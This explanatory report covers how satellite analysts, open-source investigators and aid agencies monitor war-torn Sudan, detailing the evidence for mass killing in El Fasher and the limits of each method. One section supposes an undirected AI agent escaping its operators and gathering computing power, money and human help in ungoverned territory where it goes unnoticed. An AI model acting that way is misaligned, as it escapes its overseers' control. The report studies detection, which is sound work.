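# How outside observers monitor collapsed states, and whether they could detect an AI operating there

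## What is lost when a state stops watching, and who watches from outside

A collapsed state is a country, or part of one, whose government can no longer police, count, regulate or protect what is on its territory. Somalia fitted this description in the 1990s, and large parts of Sudan have since April 2023. Most of what the rest of the world knows about such a place comes from outside observers, meaning people and organisations that gather evidence without relying on its government and mostly without being there. They work from satellite images, phone videos, news reports, surveys, internet traffic and the signals that infected computers send. Aid agencies, sanctions committees and war-crimes investigators use this evidence.

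Nearly every kind of outside observer has worked on Sudan. The war there began on 15 April 2023 between the Sudanese Armed Forces, led by General Abdel-Fattah Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force led by General Mohammed Dagalo that grew out of the janjaweed militias of Darfur, in the west. At the start, the RSF overran most of the capital, Khartoum. The army retook the city in 2025, and that October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last foothold in Darfur. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports about 13 million people displaced and nearly 60,000 killed, though aid groups warn that the death toll could be much too low. By late November 2026 RSF commanders were defecting almost weekly and the army was advancing towards Darfur, while the RSF gained ground near the Ethiopian border.

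### How a state notices things

A working government learns about trouble mostly through routine work, without having to look for anything in particular. A burglary victim goes to the police station and an officer opens a file. The electricity company reads a meter and finds a house using ten times its usual power. A telecom regulator licenses operators and approves equipment, so it has a list it can use to spot an unlicensed transmitter. A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives warnings of attacks and helps contain them. Customs officers count what crosses the border, and statisticians send people to markets to record prices.

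The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* that modern states make people and property readable through records, standard measurements and official categories. The anthropologist Azza Mustafa Babiker Ahmed applies his idea to the electricity meter in *Digitalisation infrastructure and the politics of rebuilding Khartoum*, an essay for the Norwegian research institute CMI. She writes that a house becomes visible to the state when it has an account, a payment history and a monthly obligation. After the fighting destroyed cables in her family's neighbourhood, soldiers spliced their own connections. The authorities now want owners to remove the splices, pay about four years of back rent on the meters and reactivate them. Any power that ran through the splices in the meantime presumably went unmetered.

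Sudan lost most of these routines quickly. Witnesses said that police had vanished from Khartoum's streets on the first day of fighting, according to a Reuters report that The Hindu carried in May 2023, and more than 17,000 prisoners left two jails early in the war. A trader in Omdurman, across the Nile, whose house had just been burgled, did not know whom to complain to. The police had also run customs and civil registration, so their absence affected more than crime. *Rule of law and administration of justice*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes occupied police offices, a damaged passport factory, and burned court and land records in three Darfur cities; the courts had no digital back-up.

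The police set up a website for reporting theft and sexual violence, but Global Voices' *The ongoing conflict's impact on ICT and digital transformation efforts in Sudan* (2023) reports that only 12 per cent of websites and services under Sudan's national domain worked in June 2023, and that the RSF had taken the tower that housed the government's data centre. Union of Arab Chambers' *Inflation in Sudan Jumps To 136.7% during the First Half* (2024) dates the last pre-war inflation rate to February 2023 and the next official figures to July 2024. As for customs, the finance minister said in an interview published as Gulf Today's *Sudan lost all sources of revenue in the war* (2026) that only 20 of the 70 tonnes of gold Sudan produced in 2025 left through official channels. The 70-tonne figure must be partly an estimate, since smugglers don't declare their gold.

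The collapse was never complete, and some functions have come back. *Navigating Fragile Frequencies* (Khalil, 2025) lists the telecom regulator's ordinary duties as tariffs, licences, frequencies and equipment approval. The digital-rights group Access Now recorded that the regulator suspended WhatsApp voice and video calls in July 2025. At that time the state could not find out the price of bread in Central Darfur. The national CERT dates from 2010, and its tasks include early warning, incident statistics and forensic help for the police, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Sudan Computer Emergency Response Team (Sudan CERT)*. It was at work by November 2025, when the Sudanese Cybersecurity Authority published *Authority Issues Urgent Warning About New Ransomware Targeting SME Sector* (2025). In 2026 police were again sweeping districts of Khartoum after what Sudan Tribune called a "protracted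 collapse of the local security apparatus". What the state can monitor therefore varies by office, district and month.

### Who the outside observers are

Satellite imagery analysts work in universities, human rights groups, newsrooms and governments. They search images from commercial and public satellites for burned roofs, fresh graves, vehicles or new buildings. Governments and foundations fund much of the work, and news organisations pay for some. For example, Sudan Tribune's *Darfur gold flows fuel Sudan war economy through regional smuggling routes* (2026) reproduces a commercial image that The Times had used to show activity at a gold plant.

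Open-source investigators start from what people on the ground publish, mainly videos, photographs and social media posts, and work out where and when each one was made. Many depend on grants. One such group, the London-based Centre for Information Resilience, collected the data on burned villages that the Guardian turned into a map. EUAA's *Conflict-related infrastructure damage and other war impacts* cites the map as evidence for asylum decisions.

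Conflict data projects turn news stories and reports from local contacts into database rows, each with a date, a place, the parties involved and a number of deaths. The best known is ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data). Governments and foundations usually fund these projects.

Aid agencies need to know how many people have moved, and how hungry they are, before they can deliver anything. They count arrivals, telephone households, record market prices and hire local firms to check deliveries. Most of the money comes from donor governments. In Sudan, the agencies and their research partners have taken over part of the statistics office's job. *Sudan Rural Household Survey 2023* (Kirui, Ahmed and colleagues) describes the first nationwide survey of rural households after the war began, which the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) ran with two UN agencies. A companion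 IFPRI report on urban households lists the United States Agency for International Development as the funder.

UN expert panels are small groups of specialists who investigate whether anyone is breaking Security Council sanctions. The UN funds them from its budget. They interview witnesses, trace weapons by serial number, and request flight, company and bank records from governments that may not answer.

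Internet measurement groups work at universities and at companies that carry web traffic. They send test messages to a country's networks, track the routes that networks announce to one another, or count the traffic that arrives. Research grants support the university groups, and the companies pay for their own.

Foreign cyber response teams include other countries' CERTs, security companies and a few non-profits, which are funded by taxpayers, customers and donors. They rely on telemetry, the data that devices and security software send automatically to a company or research group. They also run sinkholes, which are servers that receive the traffic infected machines would otherwise send to their controllers.

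All of these people depend on funding from others. Freedom House's *Sudan*, the 2025 entry in its yearly survey of internet freedom, includes a note that the organisation had to shorten the report because of budget constraints.

### From a signal to a response

However different their raw material, these observers go through the same steps:

1. Signal. Something measurable reaches the observer, such as an image, a post, a price or a count of network traffic.
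2. Anomaly. The observer notices a departure from the normal pattern, whatever its cause.
3. Verification. Independent evidence confirms that the event happened and that the anomaly is not an error in the data.
4. Attribution. The observer establishes who or what caused it.
5. Response. Someone with the means to act does so.

A channel can succeed at the early steps of this chain and fail at later ones. Suppose a family's electricity use triples in a month. The utility has the reading (a signal) and last year's bills to compare it with, so it also has an anomaly. The reading alone cannot show whether the meter is broken or, if it works, whether the extra power is going to a new heater, a neighbour's illegal connection or a room full of computers. Normally a technician visits to find out. In a collapsed state, the utility may still receive the reading but often has no technician to send.

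Observers could verify the countrywide telecoms blackout of February 2024, since nobody denied that it had happened, but reports conflicted on who caused it. The News International's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* drew on sources who blamed the RSF, while Radio Dabanga's *Three years of blackouts in western Sudan* relays an analysis that attributed the loss of service in RSF-held areas to army orders.

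### Errors, base rates and ground truth

A false negative is a real event that observers miss. The African digital policy group CIPESA reported that most internet measurement tools showed no disruption in Sudan when the war began, although the web company Cloudflare saw traffic drop on the first day. A false positive is an alarm raised when no such event happened, as when an analyst mistakes a farmer's field-clearing fire for an attack on a village. Making a method more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

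The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain the thing sought. In an invented example, an analyst screens 10,000 buildings for hidden computing, and 10 of them contain it. The method detects 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It yields 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so inspectors who followed them up would find hidden computing at only about one address in 23. If the analyst instead uses a method with the same error rates to look for burned buildings in a town after an attack, where 1,000 of the 10,000 have burned, it yields 900 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so five alarms in six are real.

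To learn a remote method's error rates, observers need to check its findings against ground truth, which is independent evidence from the place itself. This evidence can come from a visit, a witness or a hospital register. It is scarce in a collapsed state for the same reason that observers use remote methods there, so they often have to guess a method's accuracy in Sudan from its accuracy somewhere safer.

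### Why war spoils the baseline

An observer can identify an anomaly only by comparing a signal with its baseline, or normal pattern. In peacetime this takes some care but is manageable. When Cloudflare compared Sudan's traffic after 15 April 2023 with the weeks before, it had to allow for a dip each evening at sunset, when people broke the Ramadan fast. War makes the comparison harder because many things change at once. Cloudflare's *Effects of the conflict in Sudan on Internet patterns* (2023) notes that the fall in traffic might reflect people fleeing as well as failed networks, which are hard to tell apart from a traffic count alone.

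Electricity data has the same problem. ABC News' *Sudan’s war-driven blackouts push residents toward solar power* reports a UN estimate of $3 billion in damage to the grid and a growing trade in solar panels. No utility records the panels' output, so low grid use could mean that a neighbourhood is empty, cut off, or running on solar power.

The baseline itself is sometimes partly guesswork. Siri reports in *Sudan inflation accelerates as food and transport costs drive fresh price surge* that the Central Bureau of Statistics has collected no prices in Central Darfur since the war began or in North Darfur since October 2025. For North Darfur, the bureau averages the monthly changes in two neighbouring states. An economist Siri interviewed called this accepted practice but warned that the figures become less reliable the longer estimates stand in for data. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan inflation slows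 to 68% amid war-driven price pressures* (2026) explains that the North Darfur figure is an estimate, but still ranks it alongside real measurements and lists the state among those with the sharpest falls in inflation.

An analyst can compare every reading with the last quiet month before the war, but then almost every reading is an anomaly and the alarms mean little. Comparing each month with the one before produces fewer alarms, but anything that arrived during the chaos and stayed becomes part of the normal pattern.

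### The two questions

What do outside observers reliably detect in a collapsed state, and what do they miss? Could they notice an AI system operating there and recognise it as an AI?

The AI question concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal using tools such as a computer or a network. Someone may be using the agent, as a criminal group might for fraud. AI safety researchers also worry about undirected AI, meaning an agent that no person is currently directing, for instance because its operators have lost control of it. Such an agent would need computers to run on and money to pay for them, and it might need people to do physical work. A badly governed territory might offer some of these with little scrutiny, because the offices that would ordinarily notice an odd electricity bill, an undeclared shipment or an unlicensed network link have stopped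 working. If so, outside observers would have to notice the agent, using methods they designed to find other things.

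## Satellite imagery of mass killing in Darfur

Satellites can photograph an area without permission from whoever controls it, so imagery is often the first evidence from a closed area. Analysts have used it to find burned villages in Darfur since the early 2000s. In late October 2025, within days of the killings in El Fasher, a team at Yale University found what they judged to be piles of bodies in images of the city. The reliability of such findings depends partly on how much detail the cameras can record.

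### What the sensors record

An optical satellite photographs reflected sunlight. Each pixel in its image records the average colour and brightness of one square of ground. On the sharpest commercial satellites, which companies such as Airbus and Vantor operate, that square is about 30 cm across. These satellites can return to a town at least once a day, but they photograph only a small part of the world each day, and the operators mostly point them where a customer has asked. If nobody ordered an image of a neighbourhood last month, analysts may have nothing to compare today's image with.

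The American company Planet's small satellites photograph almost all land nearly every day, but at only about 3 m per pixel. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and the US Landsat programme are coarser and less frequent, so a fire can start and burn out between two images of the same place. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) gives that interval as five to ten days.

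Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Walls return strong echoes, and a collapsed building returns a different pattern from a standing one. But radar does not record colour, so it cannot show a bloodstain or a scorched roof.

Heat sensors measure infrared radiation. Each pixel covers a square of ground hundreds of metres wide, but a flame is so much hotter than its surroundings that even a small fire can raise the reading for the whole square. NASA publishes these detections as points on a map within a few hours. Each point shows only that a square was hot, so someone still has to find out what was burning there.

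| Sensor | Width of one pixel | Time between images | Best at showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, sharpest commercial | about 0.3 m | a day or less, if ordered | vehicles, graves, body-sized objects |
| Optical, daily | about 3 m | about a day | smoke, burned buildings |
| Optical, free public | 10–30 m | 5–10 days | vegetation, large burn scars |
| Radar, free public | about 20 m | 6–12 days | widespread building damage |
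| Radar, commercial | under 1 m | hours to days, if ordered | vehicles and structures under cloud |
| Heat | 375 m to 1 km | several times a day | active fires |

An adult lying on the ground measures roughly 1.7 m by 0.5 m. At 30 cm per pixel, the body is about six pixels long and two wide. The analyst sees a short bar with no face, limbs or clothing, and a rolled carpet would look much the same. At 3 m per pixel, the body covers about 9 per cent of a single pixel and can only change that pixel's shade slightly.

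Groups of bodies are easier to see than single ones. Twenty bodies side by side would cover about 17 square metres, which is nearly 190 pixels in the sharper image but only about two in the coarser one. If the bodies are piled up, observers can't count them from the pile's outline.

### Burned villages

Buildings are much easier to see in satellite images than bodies, and imagery work in Darfur began with buildings. The janjaweed militias burned hundreds of villages there from 2003. A thatched hut about 5 m across leaves a roofless ring when it burns, and analysts could recognise that ring in the commercial images of the time. Until 2014, US rules prevented American companies from selling most customers images sharper than 50 cm per pixel. At that resolution, a hut is ten pixels wide and a body is about three pixels by one. The US government used images of destroyed villages in its 2004 investigation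 of the violence, and Amnesty International later published before-and-after pairs.

The actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast founded the Satellite Sentinel Project in 2010, when southern Sudan was about to vote on independence. They hoped that publishing satellite images of troop movements within days would deter attacks. The company DigitalGlobe supplied the images and a team at Harvard analysed them. In 2011 the project reported apparent mass graves in Kadugli, in South Kordofan. Nathaniel Raymond, who ran the Harvard team, now directs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, which did the El Fasher work.

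People still do much of this searching by eye. Atwal and colleagues tried to automate the detection of fires using Planet's daily images. Their program cuts each image into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, about 96 m on a side. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each tile into 128 numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. It had learned to do so from 233 scenes in a public collection of disaster images, without any labelled fires from Sudan. The program then compares the numbers for the same tile before and after a reported attack. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, the score is

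1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The score is close to 0 when the ground has not changed and rises as the two lists become more different. Tiles that score above a threshold count as possible fire damage.

The researchers tested the program on five events from 2024. After other sources had reported each attack, at least three analysts had marked the burned tiles in the scene. Precision is the share of flagged tiles that had burned, and recall is the share of burned tiles that the program flagged.

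| Event | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market, Omdurman, 25 May | 68% | 75% |
| Eastern El Fasher, 9–11 May | 62% | 66% |
| Muqrin village, 13 April | 79% | 82% |
| Jaranga village, 13 April | 60% | 64% |
| Sarafaya village, 13 April | 80% | 83% |

The best of three conventional methods had a recall of between 48 and 70 per cent. In good conditions, the new program could deliver a result 24 to 30 hours after the satellite took the image. Most of that delay was Planet's delivery time. The program tended to mistake old burn marks and dark debris for new fires, and it missed fires smaller than a pixel. In El Fasher, images with eight colour bands gave slightly worse results than images with four.

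These figures come from favourable cases. The researchers chose events with a cloudless image within a day, and they already knew that something had burned in each scene. The samples are also small. The Sarafaya scene contains roughly 235 tiles, fewer than a tenth of them burned, so a difference of a few tiles would change the percentages noticeably.

The program's usefulness also depends on how common burned tiles are. If 10 per cent of the El Fasher tiles had burned, the reported precision and recall would imply false alarms on about 4.5 per cent of the unburned tiles. At the same rates, a search of 10,000 tiles of which only 10 had burned would find about 7 of them and raise about 450 false alarms. Atwal and colleagues intend the program for checking places where someone has already reported an attack, which avoids most of this problem. Using it to search all of Darfur without such reports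 would give analysts far too many false alarms to check.

### El Fasher before and after

The siege of El Fasher began with fires of this kind. In *Written Testimony* to a UK parliamentary committee (Raymond, 2026), the lab's director recalls a report of 16 April 2024 on arson attacks against nine villages west of the city, which declared that the siege had begun. Over the next year and a half the RSF cut off food, water and medicine. From May 2025 analysts could also watch an earth wall going up around the city, and by late August the lab had measured more than 31 km of it. Survivors described trenches more than 2.5 m deep along the wall to the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan. The mission interviewed 320 victims and witnesses for *Sudan: hallmarks of genocide in El Fasher* (2026).

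The killing was harder to observe by satellite than the wall, which is long and stays in place. The army withdrew on 25 October 2025, and the RSF entered early the next day, when an estimated 260,000 people were in the city. The lab compared images from 27 October with older ones of the same streets and found body-sized objects and reddish patches of ground that had not been there before, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025).

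A satellite image of a former children's hospital that the RSF was using as a detention site showed people standing in a line. The next day's image showed a pile in the corner, and Raymond told ABC News (2025) that the pile's colour and length were consistent with those people.

The lab published its main report on 16 December. It had examined about 700 square kilometres, including the city and the land inside the earth wall, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher*. In images from 26 October to 1 November, it found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains. It tracked each cluster until 28 November, by which time 108 had changed in size, including 57 that were no longer visible.

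The largest group, 52 clusters, was in Daraja Oula, the neighbourhood where many civilians had taken refuge. The lab also found at least 20 instances of burning and eight patches of disturbed earth, seven of them in Daraja Oula. Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025) reports these details, but its headline wrongly describes the clusters as possible mass graves. Only the eight patches were possible mass graves, and the lab could not say with high confidence that all eight were.

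The absence of ordinary funerals was further evidence. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that analysts counted around 90 burial mounds in the Daraja Oula cemetery in the weeks before the city fell, but no new ones between 26 October and 28 November. Burials may not have stopped everywhere at once. Sudan Tribune's *RSF continues body disposal operations in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) reports that the lab had earlier found about five new mounds at a second cemetery in images from 25 October to 1 November, though some of those graves could date from just before the RSF arrived.

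The analysts used several clues together to argue that the objects were bodies. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) lists their size, when they appeared, and reddish stains nearby that later turned brown, as blood does when it oxidises. The analysts also argued that debris does not usually vanish, burn or get buried within a few weeks, but many of these objects did.

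Each clue is weaker alone. People fleeing under fire drop bags and blankets, which can be the size of a body and appear on the same day as bodies would. The lab linked 33 of the 38 stains to clusters, so most of the 150 clusters probably had no visible stain. And 42 clusters did not change in size during the month, so the argument that bodies were being disposed of is less useful for them. Some of the 150 clusters may well not be bodies.

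But evidence from other sources supports the overall finding. A fighter's video shows ten detainees being shot beside the earth wall, and the lab matched it to a pile with the same position and orientation in that day's satellite image. The lab had also found disturbed earth and objects consistent with bodies at the children's hospital. Survivors from the hospital told the UN mission that they had heard a mass shooting on 27 October and that the RSF had later forced them to bury dozens of people. They had been inside the building, so their accounts are about as close to ground truth as outsiders have for El Fasher. Given this evidence, the imagery as a whole is hard to explain without mass killing.

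### How many people died

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its own count in February 2026. It documented more than 6,000 killings between 25 and 27 October, at least 4,400 in the city and more than 1,600 along the roads out, according to the press statement carried by allAfrica. Its investigators interviewed 146 victims and witnesses who had fled to eastern Chad and Sudan's Northern state (Geeska, *Like the day of judgement” UN documents over 6,000 killed*, 2026). They checked the testimony against other sources, videos and satellite images (JURIST, *UN rights office says RSF atrocities committed during capture of Sudan city*, 2026).

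The office's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. It corroborates information through multiple independent sources, according to OHCHR (2024), an earlier report on the siege. Many of the deaths it counted in October 2025 must come from witnesses' estimates of large killings, since the total is about 41 deaths per interview. For example, around 500 people died in an attack on one university dormitory. The count could easily leave out a group's deaths if no survivor reached an investigator, and the office called the true toll ["undoubtedly significantly higher"](UN News).

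OHCHR counted killings over three days that it could support with testimony, while the lab counted places where bodies seemed to be lying in the open and followed those places for a month. A cluster might hold anywhere from a few people to hundreds, and someone who died in a cellar might appear in OHCHR's count but would not appear in the lab's. Neither number is an estimate of the total death toll.

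The lab also gave a much larger figure in its December report, where it described the number of objects consistent with human remains as "likely in the tens of thousands". It warned, however, that its evidence "cannot be used to estimate the number of people who have died". An academic had already given British members of parliament a "low estimate" of 60,000 dead at a private briefing, according to *At least 60,000 murdered in Sudanese city, which resembles ‘a slaughterhouse’* (The Irish Times, 2025). Raymond testified that as many as 60,000 people "may have been murdered" in October and November. He based this on reports from people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and the clusters.

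Subtraction using UN figures gives a similar result. Of the 260,000 people in the city, about 106,000 had fled by mid-December, and the World Food Programme thought 70,000 to 100,000 might still be trapped. That leaves 54,000 to 84,000 unaccounted for. However, nobody took a census during the siege. If the starting population was really 200,000, the same subtraction leaves at most 24,000 people, and it gives a negative number if 100,000 were still trapped. Missing people may also be in detention or in villages where nobody has registered them.

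The clusters don't establish how many people died. To account for 60,000 bodies, the 150 clusters would need to contain 400 each on average, although many bodies were presumably indoors, underground or scattered along the roads. Darfur's governor claimed 27,000 deaths. Estimates for the whole country vary just as widely. allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026) cites one monitoring organisation's count of around 19,000 direct deaths that year and other teams' figures of more than 70,000. There is good evidence for several thousand deaths in El Fasher. Tens of thousands is plausible, but 60,000 is an informed guess based mostly on evidence other than satellite images.

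### What imagery misses

Satellite imagery does not show bodies that are under a roof. The UN mission cites an estimate that the RSF killed more than 460 patients and others at the Saudi Hospital, many of them in the wards, and the lab found four clusters there. At El Fasher University the lab found five clusters in the compound, while one witness told the mission that there were 150 to 200 bodies inside a building. In both places the imagery identified the right site but gave little indication of how many people had died.

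Optical satellites also miss what happens at night. Survivors told the mission that they often left in small groups after dark or early in the morning to avoid detection. Middle East Eye reported that in the first days the lab saw no sign of flight on the scale of an earlier exodus from a nearby camp, which added to fears that most residents were dead or trapped. The International Organization for Migration counted 36,000 people who had fled by the end of that week and about 106,000 by mid-December. Some left later, but many had probably walked out without appearing in any image. Cloud causes similar gaps. The city fell at the start of the dry season, when skies over Darfur are usually clear, but an attack in the rainy months could have gone unphotographed for days.

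Starvation leaves hardly any direct trace. During the siege people ate animal feed and hides soaked in water, and no satellite can record that. Analysts can only look for causes and consequences, such as burned farms or empty markets. In October 2026 the lab used vegetation in this way. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red light, so analysts calculate an index from the two:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

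The index rises as plants spread. Radio Dabanga's *Sudan war* (2026) reports that the lab used Sentinel-2 images from January to March 2026 and found the index 9 per cent above the 2019 to 2023 average across the city. The lab thought this was because people, animals and vehicles no longer kept the plants down. A wet year could also raise the index, but rain would not easily explain why it rose 13 per cent in the south-east and under 3 per cent in the district where RSF fighters and most of the remaining residents were. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that people had gone, but it does not show whether they had fled, starved or been shot.

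Satellite images normally cannot identify a killer. The lab saw vehicles of types the RSF uses beside at least 31 clusters, but the images don't show who was driving them. Attribution was easier than usual in El Fasher because the RSF controlled the city, survivors identified its fighters and commanders, and fighters posted videos of themselves killing people. The same images would leave much more doubt about who was responsible in a town that changed hands twice in a week.

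### Warnings before the city fell

The lab had been predicting an attack for more than two years. Raymond testified that by July 2023 it had concluded that the RSF would probably attack El Fasher, and that capturing the city would lead to mass killing of the Fur and Zaghawa, two non-Arab peoples. Its analysts had traced the pattern of burned settlements across Darfur and judged that the RSF was moving to encircle the city. That month he urged Security Council members to send peacekeepers from South Sudan before the rains ended and the roads became passable, though he admitted that the council was unlikely to act.

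In January 2024 the lab turned down further US State Department money so that it could issue warnings independently. It published nearly 70 reports during the siege, about one every nine days. By June 2024 it was reporting the destruction of Zaghawa neighbourhoods. Raymond told The National that this confirmed the lab's worst fears (*Sudan satellite images show hundreds of new graves across Darfur*, 2024).

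Besides analysing imagery, the lab bought access to commercial phone-location data and followed phones from RSF bases. Raymond told MPs in the House of Commons International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that one phone travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, at a time when no commercial flight ran between them. He took this as evidence that the United Arab Emirates supports the RSF, which the Emirates deny. The lab kept the data secret for two years so that it could continue using it.

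One response briefly had a visible effect. On 13 June 2024 the Security Council passed resolution 2736, which demanded that the RSF halt the siege. According to Raymond, the lab then saw RSF vehicles stop moving, and tens of thousands of civilians used the pause to escape. A confidential source told the lab that the Emirates had ordered the halt. The images could confirm only that the vehicles had stopped, so that explanation depends on the source. The attack resumed when, in Raymond's view, the RSF and its backers saw that nobody would enforce the resolution.

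On 26 September 2025 the lab told British diplomats at the UN that the city was about to fall. Its analysts could see vehicles in position to breach the last minefield. They drafted a message for one diplomat to send to London, asking the government to plan for mass killing. The RSF captured the city on 26 October.

The lab was right about what would happen but less reliable about when. In November 2023, almost two years before the city fell, it judged an assault imminent. In 2024, British officials asked the lab to say only once, when it was sure, that the city was falling. Officials who have heard several urgent warnings have some reason to ask for this, but the request encourages analysts to wait until there is little time left to act.

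Raymond blames politics for the failure to respond, and told the committee that British ministers had put relations with the Emirates first. Kate Ferguson, co-director of the charity Protection Approaches, told the committee that an official aid review had found the Foreign Office chose the "least ambitious option" in a paper on protecting civilians in Sudan. She attributed some such decisions to the department's structure and culture. Both witnesses had spent years pressing the government to do more, so they were not neutral. But the UN mission also concluded that no party had taken effective measures to protect the people of El Fasher, despite repeated warnings.

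## Verifying videos, photographs and posts

Phone videos can record faces, uniforms and voices, which satellites cannot. Outsiders can name some of the killers in El Fasher largely because RSF fighters posted phone videos on TikTok, Facebook and Telegram. But a clip is useful as evidence only if investigators can establish where and when it was filmed and rule out fabrication.

The main written standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), produced jointly by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: search, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators usually repeat these phases several times, because one video leads to searches for others.

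### Finding and saving material

Investigators search for place names, hashtags and commanders' names in every relevant language, and they monitor accounts that have posted useful material before. They should write down their search terms so that others can see what the search might have missed. They then quickly judge whether an item is relevant and plausible, and whether it may soon disappear. Platforms are especially likely to remove graphic videos, which are often the best evidence of a crime, so investigators save these first and finish checking them later.

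For material that may go to court, OHCHR's minimum is to save the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. It is good practice to also save the video file, the comments, details of the uploader and a hash value, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing a single pixel would almost certainly change the code, so a matching code years later shows that nobody has altered the file since an investigator saved it, though the video could already have been fake when it was saved. Investigators also log everyone who has held the file and what they did with it (the chain of custody), and they work only on copies.

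Saving posts early mattered in El Fasher. One RSF commander's TikTok account, which carried a video of fighters mocking two detained men, disappeared after 26 October 2025. The video still appears as evidence in the Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher* (2026) because the centre's analysts had saved a copy.

### Establishing place, time and origin

Geolocation means working out where the camera stood. Investigators list the fixed things in the frame, such as towers, road junctions, trees and hills, and look for a satellite image that shows them in the same arrangement. A water tower proves little, since many towns have one like it, but a tower, a bend in the road and three trees in the right order are unlikely to occur together twice. Open country is harder to geolocate. BBC's *New videos show executions after militia takes key Sudan city* reported that most early clips from around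 El Fasher came from sandy places with few landmarks. At that stage the broadcaster's verification team could pinpoint only one of the execution videos, from a university building.

Chronolocation means working out when someone filmed. If an upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, *a*, satisfies

tan *a* = *h* / *s*.

An analyst who knows the place and the approximate date can look up when the sun stood at the angle a shadow indicates. The sun reaches that angle once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which is right. Shadows can also show the order in which clips were filmed. After a killing in Omdurman, the Centre for Information Resilience used them in *Killings in Salha neighbourhood Omdurman* to confirm that footage of bodies on a road came later than footage of detainees walking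 down the street.

Shadows are much less useful for finding the date, because the sun follows almost the same path from one day to the next. To date a video, analysts look for something that changed, such as a burned roof or a plume of smoke. Weather records can rule out some days, although they help little in Darfur's dry season. One of the El Fasher videos shows a long column of detainees on a dirt road with fresh vehicle tracks. The tracks do not appear in a satellite image from 25 October, and someone is heard mentioning Sunday, so the Centre for Information Resilience dated the video to Sunday 26 October.

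The time of posting gives the latest date a clip could have been filmed. Investigators then run frames through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online. A copy from 2019 would show that the clip was filmed that year or before. Finding no earlier copy is weaker evidence that the clip is new, since it may have circulated in private messaging groups first, so OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online". Platforms usually remove the hidden data that records when and where a phone filmed a clip, so investigators also examine the uploader's earlier posts, location and loyalties.

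Captions are often wrong even when the footage is real. Several accounts said that a video of an execution among at least a dozen bodies came from El Fasher's Saudi Hospital. The Centre for Information Resilience matched the building to a medical faculty at the university, only about 300 metres from the hospital by the centre's coordinates. Anyone who trusted the caption would have treated evidence of one massacre as evidence of another.

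### The convoy at the earth wall

The centre's Sudan Witness project reconstructed the morning of 27 October from videos that supporters of both sides had posted. The key clip appeared on a pro-army Facebook account sixteen days later, on 12 November. It shows armed men, some in civilian clothes, firing from behind the earth wall around the city.

Bushes beyond the wall matched those in a 27 October Telegram video of burning vehicles. Peaks on the horizon matched a terrain program's outline of a hill called Jebel Wana, as seen from a point about 12 km north-west of the army's main base. The two clues are independent and lead to the same spot, so there is little doubt about the location.

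The man filming gives the date as Monday 27 October, and 27 October was a Monday. A speaker can lie, so the analysts also compared a tree's height with its shadow. The best fit was 07:09, within a range of about 06:30 to 07:30. Even a rough measurement narrows the time considerably at that hour, because a shadow at that place and date shrinks from about 17 times the object's height at 06:30 to 4.5 times at 07:09 and 3 times at 07:30.

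Drone footage from a pro-RSF TikTok account shows vehicles at the same gap in the wall, with flashes that look like gunfire. The vehicles are almost exactly where a satellite image of 30 October shows wrecks. The analysts also recognised two vehicles from the Facebook clip among the wrecks, including a Land Cruiser with widened wheels and a raised air intake. Staging is very unlikely because the two videos were posted by supporters of opposing sides, who had no reason to corroborate each other.

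The convoy's origin is less certain. A satellite image from the morning of 26 October shows about 31 vehicles near the airport, where there had been none a week earlier, and 31 wrecks lay at the wall. The Centre for Information Resilience judged that these were the same vehicles, probably carrying fighters from Darfur factions allied with the army and perhaps civilians. The number and timing make a match likely, but nobody identified an individual vehicle in both places, and the centre could not confirm who the people were. More than 100 bodies lay around the wrecks. Most wore civilian clothes and several were women, but there were also burned weapons, so the footage does not show how many of the dead had been fighting.

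Other clips from the same place are clearer because they show fighters shooting captives. The centre found ten videos of such killings in and around El Fasher and verified six. Five of the ten show fighters shooting 16 unarmed men near the wall, and an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu takes part in four of those five. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan mass atrocities in captured Darfur city* (2025) describes a separate effort that geolocated eight videos. Bellingcat's *Geolocating Darfur Killings of Those Escaping Al Fashir* describes the same commander shooting a wounded man at point-blank range.

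Witnesses strengthened the identification. Levinson, reporting for Reuters from the border town of Tine in Chad, wrote that one survivor had watched Abu Lulu introduce himself by name and then kill her brother. Another survivor identified him in a video that a reporter showed her. This is weaker evidence, since he was already notorious and the reporter apparently did not ask her to choose among several men. A third witness recognised his best friend among the victims, which is harder to get wrong. The insignia, the repeated appearances and the testimony make a strong case against Abu Lulu.

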